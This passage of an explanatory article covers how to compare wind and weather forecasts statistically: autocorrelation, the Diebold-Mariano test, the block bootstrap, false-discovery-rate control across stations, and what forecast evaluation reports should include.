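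| Model fitted to minimise | MAE, 200 hours | MAE, all hours | MSE, 200 hours | MSE, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12.93 | 14.27 | 3.14 | 3.46 |
| Absolute error | 13.97 | 13.54 | 3.68 | 3.46 |
| Quantile score | 15.97 | 15.29 | 4.55 | 4.63 |

Over a 200-hour period, the squared-error model has the lowest MAE, by one percentage point of capacity. Over the whole record, its MAE is 0.7 points higher than the absolute-error model's, so a buyer who judged an eight-day trial by MAE would have chosen the wrong model.

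### Why 200 hours are not 200 pieces of evidence

Hourly errors come in runs, so an extra hour adds less new evidence than an independent case would. Suppose that the difference between two forecasts' scores has a correlation of ρ from one hour to the next, ρ² over two hours, and so on. The average of n such hours is then about as precise as the average of

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent values. With ρ = 0.8, 200 hours are worth about 22.

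Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2019), in *Expert Group Report on Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*, consider 30 independent cases adequate. They say that weather is typically correlated over three to four days, so a continuous trial needs 90 to 120 days to provide that many. They recommend at least three months and ideally a year.

This rule is weak because the sample needed depends on how different the forecasts are. With 30 independent cases, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√30, or 18%, of the standard deviation of the differences. The average difference must be about twice that to be distinguishable from chance, and two good forecasts often differ by less. A three-month trial also covers only one season.

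Comparing forecasts case by case makes better use of a small sample. Möhrlen and colleagues give the example of six models at 29 wind farms in northern Germany. The farms differed so much that the models' RMSEs largely overlapped, and only a simple power-curve model was clearly worse than the rest. Subtracting a reference model's RMSE at each farm removed much of that variation, and two more models were then significantly worse than the reference.

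### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the usual test for such differences in 1995. The first step is to score both forecasts for every hour t and subtract one score from the other:

d(t) = score of forecast 1 − score of forecast 2

The score can be the squared error, the absolute error or another measure that gives a value for each hour. The second step is to calculate the average difference, d̄, and the autocovariances, which measure how much the differences k hours apart resemble each other:

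γ(k) = (1/n) Σ [d(t) − d̄] [d(t − k) − d̄]

For k = 0, this is the ordinary variance. The last step is to divide the average difference by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √{[γ(0) + 2γ(1) + … + 2γ(h − 1)] / n}

If the forecasts are equally good in the long run and the sample is large, DM approximately follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Values beyond ±1.96 then occur about 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a DM at least as far from zero as the one observed, assuming the forecasts are equally good.

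The six hours of wind speeds used earlier are far too few for a real test, but they show the arithmetic. Forecast 1 is the original, and forecast 2 is 1.2 m/s too high every hour. The differences in absolute error are −0.2, −1.2, −0.2, −0.2, 1.8 and −1.2 m/s. Their average is −0.2 and their variance is 1.0. Ignoring the autocovariances, DM is −0.2/√(1/6) = −0.49 and the p-value is about 0.62, so there is no evidence that either forecast is better.

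The autocovariances matter most when they are positive. Suppose that over 200 hours the average difference is 0.2 m/s and the standard deviation is 1 m/s. If we leave out the autocovariances, DM is 2.83 and the p-value is 0.005. If the differences have the correlations described above, with ρ = 0.8, including the autocovariances makes the sum in the square brackets nine times as large, so DM falls to 0.94 and the p-value rises to 0.35.

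The user has to choose h, which should be large enough to include all the important autocovariances. But including too many terms can make the sum negative, and the formula needs its square root. In the six-hour example, going up to γ(3) makes the sum −0.33. The usual remedy is Newey-West weighting, which gives less weight to longer gaps and keeps the sum from becoming negative.

*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of economic forecasts, uses a correction of this type and then adjusts for small samples by multiplying DM by

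√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

With 200 hours and h = 24, this factor is 0.88. It would reduce a DM of 2.10 to 1.85, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

Messner and colleagues applied the test to squared errors over all 6,789 hours. The p-value was 0.98 for the absolute-error and squared-error models, as expected since their MSEs were equal, and 9.7e-09 for the quantile and squared-error models. The second p-value implies a DM of about 5.7 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.6 for the MSE difference of 1.17. The quantile model's MSE is therefore probably 22–45% higher than the squared-error model's, which is more useful to know than the p-value. This result applies only to squared error, since the quantile model was the best of the three on its own score.

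A high p-value does not prove that two forecasts are equally good. Messner and colleagues wrongly explain a p-value above 0.05 as a greater than 5% chance that the two methods perform the same. The calculation assumes that the methods perform equally, so it cannot give the probability that they do.

### When the test fails

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that the test for equal predictive accuracy can be seriously misleading when the score differences are strongly autocorrelated. In its example, which compares inflation forecasts with two naive benchmarks, the test failed under squared error because the benchmarks were not optimal for that measure. A wind forecast whose bias drifts slowly with the seasons could cause a similar problem, so plotting the score differences over time is a useful check before trusting the p-value.

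Rare events cause a different problem. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) examines forecasts of a range that the outcome should rarely leave. When two such ranges are compared, the narrower one scores better as long as every outcome stays inside both, so the test can confidently favour it even if it is too narrow. In a simulated example with 250 observations, the test favoured the narrower range in 12% of samples. The paper argues that the real sample size is the number of misses. Similarly, a year with two gales provides a sample of two for judging gale forecasts, even though it contains thousands of hours.

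### Resampling blocks of time

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeated sampling instead of a formula. Each repetition draws n values at random, with replacement, from the n hourly score differences and averages them, so some hours can appear more than once and others not at all. After a thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the averages is an approximate 95% interval for the true difference. The method also works for scores that are not simple averages, such as a correlation or a KGE, if each draw takes the observation and both forecasts for the same hour.

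Drawing single hours ignores that errors come in runs. Suppose a year contains one storm in which forecast A was much better than B for 24 hours. Nearly every resample will include between 14 and 34 storm hours, so A's advantage looks dependable, even though another year might have two such storms or none. Drawing blocks of, say, five consecutive days keeps the storm together if it falls within one block. About 37% of the resamples then leave the storm out and others include it two or three times, which gives a wider and more realistic interval.

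The blocks should be longer than the correlation lasts, and the record must be long enough to contain many of them. A year contains 73 five-day blocks, but a 200-hour trial contains fewer than two, which is too few for any resampling method.

Messner and colleagues drew 250 bootstrap samples by resampling single hours, and they warn that this can make results look more certain than they are. They also write that the bootstrap makes apparent the difference in MSE between the squared-error and absolute-error models. That is hard to reconcile with their results, since both models have an MSE of 3.46 and the p-value is 0.98.

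With several stations, one must also choose whether to resample days or stations. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind forecasts at 12 stations from 2016 to 2022. The RMSE was 2.89 m/s for ECMWF's physics-based model, 2.94 m/s for GraphCast and 2.96 m/s for FourCastNet 3. These figures come from 366,585 forecast-observation pairs, but each daily forecast supplies up to 144 pairs (12 stations at 12 lead times), so there were only about 2,500 separate forecasts. Resampling blocks of days would show whether the ranking is likely to hold in other weather at the same stations, while resampling the stations, of which there are only 12, would show whether it is likely to hold elsewhere in the region.

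### A 2% improvement before and after launch

Messner and colleagues also follow a proposed improvement from tests on historical data to operational use. The benchmark model predicts power from forecast wind speed, and the proposed model adds wind direction. They fitted both models to one year of data from the same competition, minimising absolute error.

They divided the year into six pairs of months half a year apart, such as January and July. For each pair, they fitted the models to the other five pairs and tested them on that pair. This method, called cross-validation, tests every hour with a model that was not fitted to it. Keeping whole months together matters because the hours just before and after a test hour contain much of the information about it, and a model shouldn't be fitted to them.

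The proposed model had a lower MAE than the benchmark in all six parts, and its overall MAE was 0.133 of capacity, compared with 0.136 for the benchmark. The Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.002, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For a 100 MW farm, the model reduces the average error by about 0.3 MW, and whether that justifies the cost of a new system is a business decision.

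They then ran both models on the following year's data, as if in live operation, and repeated the test as the data accumulated.

| Weeks of data | p-value | Reduction in MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | −0.2% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.183 | 1.5% |
| 15 | 0.005 | 3.1% |
| 30 | 0.027 | 1.9% |
| 45 | 0.002 | 2.4% |

The improvement of about 2% persisted, but ten weeks were not enough to confirm it. In the first 30 weeks, the proposed model had the lower MAE in 17, the benchmark in 8, and they tied in 5. In week 23, the proposed model's MAE was 16% higher than the benchmark's. The weather affected the error far more than the choice of model did, since the benchmark's weekly MAE ranged from 0.077 to 0.195.

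The p-value was lower at week 15 than at week 30, so the result can depend on when testing stops. If there is no real difference, someone who tests ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 still has about a 19% chance of finding one. Setting the end date in advance avoids this.

### Testing many stations

Testing many stations creates a similar problem. If two forecasts are equally good at all 200 stations in a country, testing each at the 5% level will produce about ten false positives on average. On a map, those ten could easily be mistaken for a real effect of mountains or coasts.

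If neighbouring stations share their weather, the average number of false positives is still ten, but the number varies much more. As an extreme case, suppose the stations form ten groups of 20 and all the stations in a group give the same result. There will be no false positives about 60% of the time, and at least 20 the rest of the time. With 200 independent stations, 20 or more would occur well under 1% of the time. A cluster of significant stations is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than the same number of significant results from independent stations.

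Many researchers now control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. It then finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its limit, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

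| Rank | p-value | Limit for five stations | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the fourth station would count as significant too. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) applies this procedure to wind forecasts after a Diebold-Mariano test at each station.

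*Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of blending weather models to forecast temperature at 33 French stations and 18 lead times, or 594 combinations. The preferred method, BOA, had an overall RMSE of 1.24°C, compared with 1.31°C for the method used in the US National Blend of Models. The difference was significant in 93.3% of the combinations. Against a similar method with an RMSE of 1.25°C, BOA was significantly better in only one combination (0.2%).

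The error that each method exceeded only 5% of the time was 2.53°C for BOA and 2.64°C for the US method, but this difference was not significant in any combination. It is larger than the difference in RMSE, but far fewer hours determine it.

Benjamini-Hochberg limits the share of false positives, but it does not show how uncertain a regional average is when errors at neighbouring stations are correlated. To account for this correlation, *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, a 2026 study of particle pollution, resamples whole countries in Europe and whole states in the United States. It also reduces 8,925 pairwise tests at 425 European stations to one decision per station before applying Benjamini-Hochberg.

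*Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) instead combines the errors from 19 South African stations and ten forecast horizons in one overall test. This avoids a long list of p-values, but the 190 station-horizon pairs cover much of the same weather, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* (2026) reports p-values of 0.000 for wind speed, but recommends judging practical importance from the errors themselves because the sample is so large. Its model had an MAE 16% lower than the better baseline's, which is much more informative than the p-values.

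### What the guidelines ask for

Möhrlen and colleagues (2019) wrote the evaluation part of the first edition of the International Energy Agency's recommended practice for wind and solar forecasts. They recommend that evaluations be representative of the conditions in which people will use the forecasts, significant enough to be repeatable, and relevant to the user's costs. They suggest the bias and the normalised MAE and RMSE as a base, with other measures chosen to suit the application. The second edition, from 2022, adds more on probability forecasts. IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection* describes that edition and a project with the International Electrotechnical Commission to develop a formal standard.

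Weather services put more emphasis on common scores, such as ECMWF's mandatory scores for wind and Nurmi's minimum set. Centres can use these to compare themselves with one another and with their own past results, but the scores may not reflect a particular wind farm's costs well. The wind industry's approach reflects those costs better but makes such comparisons harder.

The two traditions overlap on yes/no events such as gales. The 2019 report takes its list of event scores from the JWGFVR guide, but wrongly gives the range of the frequency bias as 0 to 1. A forecast that predicts twice as many gales as occur has a frequency bias of 2.

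The 2019 report warns that forecasters competing for a contract can improve their averages by delivering late, when they have newer data, or by not delivering on difficult days. Möhrlen, Lerner and colleagues (2018), in *IEA Wind Recommended Practices for the Implementation of Wind Power Forecasting Solutions*, recommend dropping a case for all competitors if any forecast is missing. This is fair to the competitors, but a forecaster who skips every storm would then remove the storms from the whole trial. They also recommend scoring the reliability of delivery, which at least makes skipping visible. Filling each gap with a persistence forecast would discourage skipping more directly.

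In their later guide with worked examples, Möhrlen and colleagues report that different people often get surprisingly different scores from the same data and measures, because they treat missing values differently, reject different observations or use different formulas. Publishing the code along with the scores would settle most of these disagreements.

### What to report

A useful report of forecast errors needs only a few lines beyond the scores themselves:

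- Confirm that all the forecasts cover identical hours and stations, and give the number of missing cases. Otherwise a forecast can win by avoiding difficult weather.
- Give the units and name any divisor, because a percentage error is meaningless if readers don't know what it is a percentage of.
- Include the score of a named reference forecast for the same cases, so that readers can see how hard those cases were to predict.
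- Explain how the stations were combined, because pooling and averaging can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders.
- State the dates, the time step and the number of stations. Thousands of hourly values may come from a single season.
- Give an interval for the difference between the forecasts, and explain how it allows for correlation in time and between stations. A p-value alone does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter.
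- Name the measure that the forecasters were told to optimise. A good forecast of the median can have a poor RMSE simply because its maker was answering a different question.
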